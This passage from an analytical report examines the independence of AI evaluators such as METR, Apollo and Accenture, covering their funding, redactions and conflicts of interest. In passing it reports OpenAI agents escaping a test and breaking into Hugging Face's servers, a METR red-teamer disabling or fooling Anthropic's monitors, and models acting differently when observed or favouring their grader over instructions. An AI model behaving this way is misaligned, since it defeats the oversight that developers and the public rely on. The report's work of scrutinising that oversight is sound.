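Anthropic used that right much more freely on the main assessment, and said its redactions were meant to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers who might have interpreted it differently cannot see it.

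Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, had described this problem six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argued that the science of how people could lose control of AI is too young for outsiders simply to verify or audit companies' claims. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system would try to undermine human control, so the evidence needs to be open for others to debate. On that view, even an honest evaluator can't fully make up for a redacted report.

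The terms of METR's work also changed between projects, and did not improve steadily. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covered another part of the August report, under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto the review completely. Five months earlier, METR had published the Frontier Risk Report without giving anyone a veto.

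| METR publication in 2026 | Company's stated rights | What METR disclosed about their use |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Silent withdrawal; redaction of its own non-public information; no veto | Companies removed some supporting details without a note in the text |
| Review of misalignment claims, October | Veto; redaction of any part | No redactions; minor edits after Anthropic's comments; same conclusions |
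| Assessment of AI-accelerated research, November | Redaction of any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power. That review was relatively lightweight and relied only on the internal risk report, so it probably contained little that Anthropic needed to hide. Redactions were heaviest when METR saw the most. The number of redactions is a poor measure of how much a company has interfered, since a report may have none because the evaluator never saw anything sensitive.

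### What changed after the reports

METR's criticism led Anthropic to revise documents. After both the March and May reviews, METR expected Anthropic to update its public reports to reflect the revisions METR had already seen. These revisions could not affect the release of Claude Opus 4.6, because the model was already in public use.

One recommendation may have had a longer effect. In May, METR advised Anthropic to report evidence that would warn of faster progress earlier than a staff survey could. At least the private version of Anthropic's August risk report contained such leading indicators, and METR used one to calculate the figure of 1.97. Anthropic might have added them without METR's advice.

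The clearest change followed the November reports. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It attributed this to its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. The timing suggests that METR's review mattered, but Anthropic gave a different reason and did not concede that its July models had met the threshold.

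Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the assessment had also led many people to expect powerful AI sooner, despite the redactions. These readers seem to have trusted METR's judgment on evidence they could not see. METR's refusal of company money may have contributed to that trust, but so may its earlier research, and many of these readers already expected rapid progress.

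### Attacks over staff and social ties

Critics called METR too close to the industry despite its funding rule. In September 2026, as companies and the White House argued over who should check AI systems, some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing safety groups were too close to the leading developers. According to Curi, critics singled out people at METR for their links to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good.

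One complaint concerned METR's investigation of an incident, which OpenAI revealed in July, in which a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another complaint was that an Anthropic employee had recently left to work at METR.

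METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier companies, and a spokesperson said that Christiano had joined the board after the investigation ended. The first reply is true but doesn't address a complaint about marriage and former employers. The second is more relevant but not conclusive, because people usually discuss a board seat before they take it, and we would need to know when those discussions began and whether the investigator knew of them. If they began during the investigation, METR should have told readers or given the work to someone else. METR says its policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments of companies.

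AI companies and safety officials offered the more general defence that the research community is small and that people who have worked at frontier companies are well suited to judging their models. This is reasonable, and METR could hardly refuse to hire such people. But hiring them makes personal ties almost inevitable. A new employee from Anthropic could work on other companies' models for a year or two, but METR would lose their knowledge of Anthropic when it was most useful.

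The two accusations also imply opposite biases. Ties to a company would tempt an evaluator to be lenient, while ties to effective altruists who worry about AI catastrophes would tempt it to exaggerate the danger. METR's donors may have similar worries, and an alarming report could help it raise money. A blog post, flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, accuses METR of presenting an old problem as new in its June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and of using it to justify deeper access and a permanent role for evaluators. METR does have an interest in being needed. Refusing company money can't remove that interest and may strengthen it, because it makes METR rely on donors who think its work is urgent. But METR agreed in March, May and November that the risks from Anthropic's models were low, which an organization set on raising alarm would be unlikely to do.

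Twelve days after Curi's article, METR published written testimony that its president, Chris Painter, had given to the US Senate on the Hugging Face incident and similar ones, so the attacks did not shut METR out of government. No poll or experiment shows how many people the criticism persuaded.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator also needs a company's employees to speak freely. On 1 October OpenAI confirmed that it had parted ways with three researchers who, it said, had mishandled sensitive information, acting "outside established company procedures" (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

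One of the three, Tomek Korbak, wrote that he was told he was losing his job over how he communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He said that talking to METR was part of his job and that nobody gave him further details. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both his account and OpenAI's reply that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI did not specify what information the researchers had mishandled.

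Only Korbak connected his own dismissal with METR, so the evidence doesn't establish that OpenAI dismissed all three people for sharing information with it. Mikita Balesni, another of the three, had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring. He believed that all three had lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The public evidence doesn't show whether Korbak told METR something it was entitled to know or passed on material through a channel that a reasonable company would forbid.

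Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make METR's work harder. The three researchers said they feared a chilling effect on open discussion of safety at OpenAI. An employee who knows that a colleague lost his job after talking to METR has reason to answer its questions briefly, and METR might never learn what the employee left out. METR's refusal of OpenAI's money does not protect that employee. A written rule about what staff may tell an evaluator, with a ban on punishing anyone who follows it, would do much more to protect staff.

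OpenAI did not end all its work with METR, at least not immediately. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, ran the test and found several new vulnerabilities.

### What refusing payment bought

METR shows that an evaluator can refuse company funding and still raise a lot of money from donors, at least when they are as interested in AI as they were in 2026. A less famous evaluator might not be able to.

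METR does not seem to have gained access because it refuses payment. Anthropic also works with Accenture, which it pays, and the companies that gave METR access mainly needed an evaluator that had the right skills and that they trusted with secrets. But METR's access has been unusually good, and it has produced findings that nobody could have made from outside. In March a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, although METR adds that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

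METR's list of publications for 2026 includes at least five with findings a company might have preferred to keep quiet: its reviews of Anthropic in March, May and November, and its tests of the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Four of the five concern Anthropic. METR can find only the faults it gets a chance to look for, so this count does not show that Anthropic is the least safe company. A company can therefore expect more published criticism if it gives METR access than if it refuses, which is a serious weakness of voluntary access.

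METR's widest influence on companies came from a policy proposal rather than its testing. In 2023 it proposed a kind of policy under which developers add safeguards as their models become more capable, and many developers have since adopted one. Because they were free to write these policies themselves, adoption shows that they found the idea acceptable, but it doesn't show that METR could make them do something they opposed.

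Refusing payment has given METR security and a quick answer to one kind of suspicion. It has done nothing about silent withdrawals, redactions or employees' fear of speaking, which affected METR's published work more than a modest fee probably would have. With $71 million in new commitments, METR could make its refusal more complete by paying for at least some of the tokens it now gets free, or by publishing what they are worth.

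## Apollo Research and Accenture, evaluators paid by the companies they test

METR can turn down company fees because donors pay its staff. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization that tests whether models secretly work against their developers' intentions, asks companies to pay for its work. Accenture, a consultancy that helps businesses use AI, also charges for evaluation and has other business with the company it evaluates.

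### Apollo's case for market fees

In *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (November 2025), Apollo says it wants AI evaluation to model itself on "larger, well-established industries", and argues that evaluators should therefore receive fair compensation. It generally asks the organizations it works for to pay fair market value. Apollo considers this the right arrangement for now, but allows that other mechanisms may be promising once the field has matured.

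Apollo's brief statement omits other arguments for fees. A developer that pays for testing covers a cost its own product creates, whereas a charity that tests for free subsidizes a rich company. Fee income also grows with the number of models that need testing, while donations may not. These are good reasons to make companies pay, but not to let each company choose its evaluator. A compulsory levy, with a third party choosing the evaluators, would have the same advantages. Until such a levy exists, an evaluator without generous donors may have to either charge companies or close.

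The comparison with older industries doesn't clearly help Apollo's case. Gujarat's factories paid their auditors too little for a proper audit. When customers would rather not hear the truth, the market price of a test can fall below the cost of doing it well. Apollo seems aware of this danger, since it also commits to preventing a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality. Insisting on a decent fee may help, but only if the customer can't easily find a cheaper evaluator.

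### What Apollo's rules prevent

Apollo refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but an evaluator can still hope for repeat business. Suppose it earns $400,000 per assessment, whatever it finds, and expects four more assessments from the same company. A harsh report that ends the relationship would cost it $1.6 million in future fees.

Apollo's published rules do not limit how much of its income can come from one customer. Such a limit would be hard to keep in an industry with so few customers. An evaluator funded entirely by fees from four frontier companies would get at least a quarter of its income from one of them. Multi-year contracts that a company could not cancel because of a finding would reduce the pressure on the evaluator until renewal approached.

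Apollo also refuses grants and investments from companies it tests or expects to test, though it accepts payment for the testing itself. Without this rule, a company could pay a modest fee for an assessment and separately give Apollo a much larger sum with no visible link to the report. But the rule does not mention sales of other products or services, so as worded it would let Apollo sell its product Watcher to a company it tests.

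Apollo bars anyone with a financial interest in a company from taking part in that company's evaluation. This rule covers an employee who owns shares, but probably not one who hopes to work for the company next year or has close friends there. It also can't cover the interest that all of Apollo's staff share in keeping a good customer, because excluding everyone with that interest would leave nobody to do the evaluation.

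Finally, Apollo turns down work that would misrepresent its research or results. This policy should protect it from a customer who plans to quote only the favorable parts of a report. But it does not require anyone to publish the report, so a company with several accurate reports could still release only the most favorable one.

Apollo starts each new project at its most restrictive level of privacy, and anyone who wants to share more has to justify it. This is sensible for research that could help someone cause harm, but outsiders can't tell whether Apollo withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it would have embarrassed a customer.

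### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic announced Accenture as its first embedded evaluator in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026). Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, test their safeguards, and assess their alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to follow a model through training and speak directly to staff.

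Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That averages $200 million a year from each, nearly three times the total that METR's donors promised over six months in 2026. But the $1 billion is an expectation rather than a commitment, and it could cover hiring and training as well as testing Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show how much Accenture will earn from evaluating Anthropic.

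Accenture's other business with Anthropic is more worrying than the fee. In December 2025 the companies announced a joint business group with "a dedicated practice built around Claude", Anthropic's AI model, and training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff (Anthropic, 2025). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to Stanciuc.

These ties give Accenture mixed incentives. As a customer, it would want to know about a fault in Claude before its own programmers ran into it. But it also sells other businesses help with using Claude, and those businesses might hesitate if they read about the fault. Accenture therefore has good reason to test Claude thoroughly and tell Anthropic what it finds, but less reason to tell the public.

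Accenture's size gives its independence some protection. It could survive losing one evaluation contract much more easily than a small nonprofit, and it might lose clients in other industries if a false report caused a scandal. But if it hopes to recover its investment by evaluating more AI companies, those companies will notice how it treats Anthropic.

Anthropic openly acknowledges the funding problem. Stanciuc reports that it would prefer pooled or government money but is paying Accenture directly because neither exists yet. This explanation is only partly convincing, because although Anthropic couldn't set up a government programme, it could have given money to a third party and let that body choose the evaluator. Its expected $200 million a year is four times the most that Koivula and Tlaie suggested each company might contribute to a voluntary fund.

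A fund that only Anthropic paid into would still have depended on Anthropic, but Anthropic could not have picked its own business partner as its evaluator. In Anthropic's defence, a fund would have taken time to set up, and Amodei had made his promise of embedded evaluators only that month.

### Whether Accenture counts as independent

In October, Anthropic published its criteria for evaluators. Evaluators need financial and operational independence and expertise in testing frontier models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. In the same announcement, Anthropic named Accenture as an evaluator, alongside METR and SecureBio, so it presumably thinks Accenture qualifies.

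Accenture probably meets Anthropic's criterion for financial independence, because it has so many other clients. Operational dependence is harder to judge. Accenture could move its programmers to a competitor's tool, but it has built a business group around Claude, so a dispute with Anthropic would be expensive. Under Anthropic's criteria, a small nonprofit that earned 40 per cent of its income from testing Anthropic's models, and had no other dealings with the company, could oddly look less independent than a large consultancy that helps sell them.

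The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on the same day as the Accenture announcement, with more than 100 signatories. Under its minimum conditions, evaluators may charge fixed fees, but frontier companies should not own or govern them, or have "other significant commercial business" with them. On a plain reading, Accenture fails that last condition. Apollo could meet it while charging for every assessment, as long as it did not sell the same company much else.

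The Forum's condition is better than a test of financial dependence alone. A company that is unhappy with an evaluator's report can threaten to end any business they do together. An evaluator that also resells the company's products could therefore lose far more than its testing fee over a harsh report. If testing is their only business, the company has less to withdraw, and the evaluator's income at least depends on work that the public can judge. However, applying the condition strictly would exclude many large consultancies, and few other organizations could quickly assign hundreds of people to evaluation.

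The letter also asks companies to let evaluators publish their findings and evidence. Companies could redact material only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic acknowledged in its Accenture announcement that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Without such standards, the public must rely on the terms each company and evaluator agree on.

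### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI chose a mixture of paid and unpaid evaluators. On 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, it named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI as saying that they get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs.

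METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. METR will do this unpaid, as it usually does, and can set its own priorities within the run. The two organizations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also takes no payment. It discloses in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that OpenAI will cover the cost of computing and provide devices and temporary workspace. This is in-kind support, but Transluce could hardly examine unreleased models on its own equipment, and it can't use the support to pay salaries.

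Apollo's general policy suggests that OpenAI is paying it a fee. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. Its terms differ from Transluce's in several ways:

| | Apollo | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from OpenAI | Probably a fee | No fee, but computing, devices and workspace |
| Length | Four months | Six weeks |
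| Subject | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether anyone could detect it | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Planned publications | Two reports, including one that covers models' behaviour inside OpenAI | One report, covering released models only |
| Grounds for redaction | Confidential information, but not simply an unfavourable finding | Intellectual property and other non-public information |

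Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but it will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally and cannot publish any results about it. This restriction is serious because if Transluce found that OpenAI's tests worked well on released models and badly on the internal one, the public would see only the favorable results. The full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least someone outside OpenAI's management will read them.

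OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. This is a useful protection because readers can tell whether a test found nothing or never took place.

Apollo has agreed to a different restriction, which bars it from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how the lack of confirmation limits its conclusions. But employees are often most useful for describing things that left no written record, which Apollo may be unable to establish any other way.

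Goodfire is the least like an independent judge. It specializes in studying what happens inside a model as it works (interpretability), and will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training. OpenAI says the findings are mainly for its own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, perhaps more than a critical report would, but it gives the public less help in judging them.

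Goodfire also has ties to two frontier companies. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, so a competitor of OpenAI has a stake in one of OpenAI's assessors. Anthropic's definition of independence would not cover this, because it applies to whether the evaluator owns part of the developer it is evaluating. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

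Goodfire might judge OpenAI too harshly because of the investment, or too leniently because of a possible sale. Any likely testing fee would be tiny compared with $5 billion. Goodfire's leaders declined the sale, which is good evidence that they value their independence, but OpenAI could make another offer.

### Access for paid and unpaid assessors

Seven weeks before its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that meaningful testing requires access equivalent to an employee's. The paper points out that outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Those tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

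Apollo can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

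The restriction on conversations is especially unfortunate after October's dismissals, because an employee worried about a safety problem may not want OpenAI to know that they contacted an evaluator. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce accepted a shorter visit and tighter limits on publication than Apollo did, without being paid, which is evidence that Apollo did not accept its limits for the fee. Transluce said openly that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Both organizations probably decided that some access was better than none, and both hope for more later. Apollo calls its project a pilot "towards" embedded evaluation, and Transluce plans a fuller assessment in early 2027. An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has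 a reason to be tactful, whether or not the company pays it.

OpenAI's protocols also cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods". If those periods keep assessors from moving straight into jobs at OpenAI, they would address a conflict of interest that Apollo's published rules do not cover and that unpaid evaluators also face.

### Unfavourable findings by paid and unpaid evaluators

METR, the unpaid evaluator with the longest record here, published at least five sets of unwelcome findings in 2026. Apollo has also published unwelcome findings. Its joint research with OpenAI showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated or overseen, which makes reassuring test results less reliable. Another joint project found that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour their grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences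 of OpenAI's leaders.

If OpenAI paid for that work, as Apollo's policy suggests, then taking a company's money does not prevent an evaluator from publishing unfavorable findings about its models. But Apollo's findings concern how models behave, and a company can present such findings as a contribution to science. METR's harshest reviews concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its own safety claims. A company would probably find it harder to co-author a paper like that, and Apollo's joint work doesn't show whether a paid evaluator could publish one alone.

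The embedded work by Accenture, Goodfire and Transluce is too new to compare. Accenture's role began only in September, Transluce's six weeks of work begin in early December, and Apollo's four months at OpenAI will run into 2027.

Only one paid evaluator and one unpaid evaluator have much of a record, which is far too small a sample to show whether payment makes evaluators more lenient. If half of unpaid evaluators' reports contained a serious unfavourable finding and only 30 per cent of paid evaluators' reports did, a study would need more than 90 reports from each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that large a difference. It would also need to include the reports that companies kept private, since omitting them would repeat the mistake of judging a drug only by its published trials.

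More reports would not solve the selection problem, because companies choose both their paid and unpaid evaluators. OpenAI picked METR and Transluce as well as Apollo and Goodfire, and Anthropic picked both METR and Accenture. A company that feared criticism could hire a lenient consultancy and admit only the unpaid evaluators it expected to be polite. The two groups might then publish equally mild reports, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that payment made no difference to the reports.

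Anthropic could provide better evidence because it has a paid and an unpaid evaluator at the same time. It could ask Accenture and METR to examine the same model separately, with the same access and the same right to publish. If METR repeatedly found serious faults that Accenture missed or played down, the fee would be one possible explanation, along with differences in skill and Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Adding Apollo, which charges for testing but refuses grants and investments from the companies it tests, would help separate the effect of the fee from that of the other business.

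## Donors with a stake in AI companies

Apollo refuses grants from the companies it tests, but much of its early money came from a foundation whose founder had invested in one of them. Good Ventures' *Apollo Research* records a June 2023 grant of $1,535,480 to start the organization, and Good Ventures gave another $2,178,700 the following May. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and one of Anthropic's first investors.

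An evaluator funded by a donor with a stake in an AI company can truthfully say it takes no grants from AI companies. But its independence depends on how much of the company the donor still owns and how much it needs the donor's money.

### From Anthropic shares to safety grants

Anthropic raised $124 million in 2021. It said that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the round and that the other investors included Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chair. All three also fund work on AI safety, Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt through Schmidt Sciences.

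Moskovitz and Tuna give mainly through Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its staff recommend grants, and Good Ventures has funded most of them. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that Coefficient has given away $7 billion across all causes, mostly from the couple's fortune.

Some of Coefficient's grants to organizations that test AI are much larger than Apollo's. Epoch AI builds tests for AI models and publishes data on the industry. Its *Funders* lists nine grants from Coefficient since June 2022, totaling $47.8 million, almost half of it awarded in October 2026. Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, received $36 million in November 2025, according to Smith. Coefficient is also a main supporter of the safety research group FAR.AI, which raised over $30 million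 in commitments from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026).

METR has weaker ties to Coefficient. Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million in 2022 to the Alignment Research Center, where METR began. The grant was for general support, so it may have paid for the centre's other work. METR does not name Coefficient among its current donors, though its list ends with "many others".

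METR names Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Model Evaluation & Threat Research (METR)* reports that the fund's 2025 grant was $548,000 of Tallinn's money, including a matching pledge. That is less than 1 per cent of the $71 million that donors promised METR in six months of 2026. Individuals from the trading firm Jane Street have also given to METR, and Anthropic lists Jane Street as an investor in its 2026 funding round.

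Even the policy institutes that refuse corporate money have donors with a stake in AI companies. The Ford Foundation and the Omidyar Network have both funded AI Now. In 2024 they bought Anthropic shares from the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Omidyar Network described the purchase as supporting safe and responsible AI. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* reports that Omidyar spent $1.5 million and Ford, a $16 billion foundation, spent $5 million. If Ford kept its shares and they rose fiftyfold, they would be worth $250 million, still under 2 per cent of its assets. A stake that small is unlikely to influence Ford's grants.

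### Bak-Coleman's map and the argument from perception

In November 2026 Bak-Coleman published a map of the links between billionaires, AI companies, charities and the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum. It also covers people who move between these organizations. Rajiv Dattani, for example, sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the Forum member Guidelight, previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that advises large donors.

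Holden Karnofsky has some of the closest ties to AI companies. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board until 2021 and later joined Anthropic, according to Fortune (2025). He was once an unpaid adviser to METR. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Funders' own records support part of Bak-Coleman's account by showing that an Anthropic investor's foundation paid to start Apollo. But a funding link means little unless the amount is known. Tallinn's $548,000 to METR and Coefficient's $47.8 million to Epoch both link an Anthropic investor to an organization that tests models, but only the second is large enough to give a funder much leverage. Bak-Coleman also says that the map is far from exhaustive and that AI did much of the work of compiling it, so individual links are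 worth checking against the sources it cites.

Bak-Coleman's main argument is that evaluators are independent only if a reasonable outsider would see them that way. This does not require proof that any donor influenced a report. METR's own policy has a similar test, based on whether a full account of a conflict would give such a person "materially less trust in the assessment". Bak-Coleman then asks readers to imagine that the companies were BP and Shell and that a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" stood between them and their evaluators.

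Most people would probably distrust evaluators funded by donors with a stake in AI companies. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, financial ties lowered trust considerably, and the size of a fee made little difference. But the survey asked about payments to authors, and a donor's shares are a less direct tie.

The oil comparison also leaves out the order of events. Open Philanthropy was funding AI safety work before Anthropic existed, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, so Moskovitz did not take up the cause to protect his investment in the company. But his fortune came from Facebook, whose parent company, Meta, now develops frontier models too.

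### Shares given to charity

Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. According to Longterm Wiki's *Dustin Moskovitz*, Moskovitz and Tuna moved $500 million of their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit vehicle in 2025. They can't personally profit from shares they have given away, so the reply is right about those shares.

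It is unclear how much they kept. The same entry estimates the original stake at 0.8 to 2.5 per cent of Anthropic, which would be worth roughly $8 billion to $24 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. The transfer would then be a small part of the stake. These estimates deserve little confidence, because the entry also values the company at $595 billion in March 2026, while other reports give $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May. The couple have signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to donate most of their wealth, and may give away the rest.

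A charity that owns shares still benefits when their price rises, because it can make larger grants, and the groups it funds benefit too. Suppose a charity's only assets are $500 million in Anthropic shares, and it gives away a tenth of its assets each year. One evaluator gets 5 per cent of the grants, or $2.5 million. If the evaluator publishes a report that lowers the share price by 2 per cent, the charity will have $1 million less to give away each year, and the evaluator's 5 per cent will shrink by $50,000.

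The evaluator would lose fifty times as much if the charity disliked the report and ended the grant. The share price alone therefore gives a grantee little reason to be lenient, and moving the shares to charity doesn't address the larger risk of losing the grant. Good Ventures is also far less exposed to Anthropic than the hypothetical charity, at least on the latest figures. ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation* lists assets of $7.94 billion in 2024, about 16 times the reported transfer.

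### Grants without conditions

Another reply is that donors do not tell evaluators what to find. Good Ventures' records offer limited support for this. It funded Apollo's start-up costs and then gave it general support, neither of which gives a funder a say over a particular report.

Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires people who recommend grants to disclose partners, close friends and former employers where these might affect a grant, and bars staff from trading shares on a restricted list. These rules would help if a grant officer were married to someone at Anthropic, but they do not cover the main donors' investments.

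But a funder can influence evaluations by deciding which evaluators exist, even if it never dictates their findings. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that safety infrastructure like Redwood "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". That is a good reason to welcome the money, but it also indicates how much power the funder has. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations reported in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe tests of their models. Developers had done 68 per cent of the evaluations themselves. The funding behind the outside evaluations came from a few recurring sources and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

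Organizations that depend on so few funders can lose nearly all their income within a year. Redwood's revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a newsletter article that cites Redwood's tax filings. The article badly misstates Coefficient's total giving, so its other figures may be unreliable, and the timing of multi-year grants may account for much of the fall. Redwood survived by drawing on its reserves. An evaluator in that position would find it hard to ignore its main funder's views, even if the funder never mentioned a finding.

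Critics also accuse Coefficient of choosing groups that suit Anthropic. Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. According to Transformer, she said Coefficient had refused to fund the group "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Coefficient may simply think a pause is bad policy. Either way, a group that Coefficient disagrees with has few other funders to turn to, and Coefficient has asked for more funders to correct its "blind spots". Transformer published the accusation even though Coefficient is its main funder.

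### Critical grantees

The last reply is that a donor's stake does not necessarily make a grantee lenient. SaferAI, which scores AI companies on their safety practices, is a useful test because its main funder, Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has lowered Anthropic's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to the equivalent of 1.7. An organization trying to please Tallinn would be unlikely to do that.

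Anthropic still ranks first among the twelve companies SaferAI scores, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. Anthropic may deserve first place. A fair test would compare SaferAI's scores with those of raters whose donors have no stake in Anthropic. Suppose SaferAI scored Anthropic ten points above OpenAI on a 100-point scale, and the other raters scored it three points above. The seven-point difference could come from Tallinn's money or from SaferAI's choice of criteria. Researchers could investigate the effect of the criteria by applying the same ones to each rater's evidence.

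Apollo has published unwelcome findings about models, which also supports the reply. But most of those findings came from joint work with OpenAI, and Moskovitz's known stake is in Anthropic.

### Donors who own part of a competitor

An investor in Anthropic might gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. Redwood was one of the outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Eight months earlier, Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's closest competitor.

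OpenAI itself chose Redwood, presumably knowing who funded it, so it can't have expected a report written to help Anthropic. Berger also told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Outsiders can't easily test that denial, and Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives.

Criticism funded by a competitor can still be accurate. For example, the Sierra Club's criticism of coal was accurate even when Chesapeake, a gas company, was funding its campaign. Bias is more likely to affect which companies get investigated. If most evaluators had donors with Anthropic shares, they might publish five sound reports on OpenAI's faults for every one on Anthropic's, and readers couldn't detect the bias by checking each report on its own.

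METR's record is modest evidence against this kind of bias. Four of its five sets of unwelcome findings in 2026 concerned Anthropic, but METR had unusually good access to the company and, as far as is known, gets little money from the company's investors.

A donor with equal stakes in every frontier company would have no reason to favour one over another, but would still have a reason to dislike findings that hurt them all, such as evidence for a strict new law.

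### Gifts from employees

Employees of AI companies own shares too, and accountability organizations disagree about taking their money. METR now refuses all gifts from employees of frontier companies. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits, accepts them. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI, founded AVERI after leaving the company. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies, toward the $13 million it wanted to support 14 staff.

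Brundage called these donors "people who know where the bodies are buried" and said they would like more accountability. This is plausible, since an employee who cared only about the share price would be unlikely to pay for a campaign to have outsiders inspect the company, and employees who are worried about what they have seen may have few other ways to act.

AVERI's work also makes the gifts less troubling than they would be at METR, because AVERI argues for audits in general while METR judges particular companies. But AVERI helps define what a good audit is. Brundage and more than 30 others proposed four levels of assurance, from today's limited testing up to audits rigorous enough to support a treaty between nations. Employees with valuable shares might sincerely want audits and still prefer a level that reassures customers without delaying a release. There is no evidence that AVERI's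 donors have pressed for this. The Decoder does not report how much of the $7.5 million came from employees, so it is hard to judge how much influence they could have.

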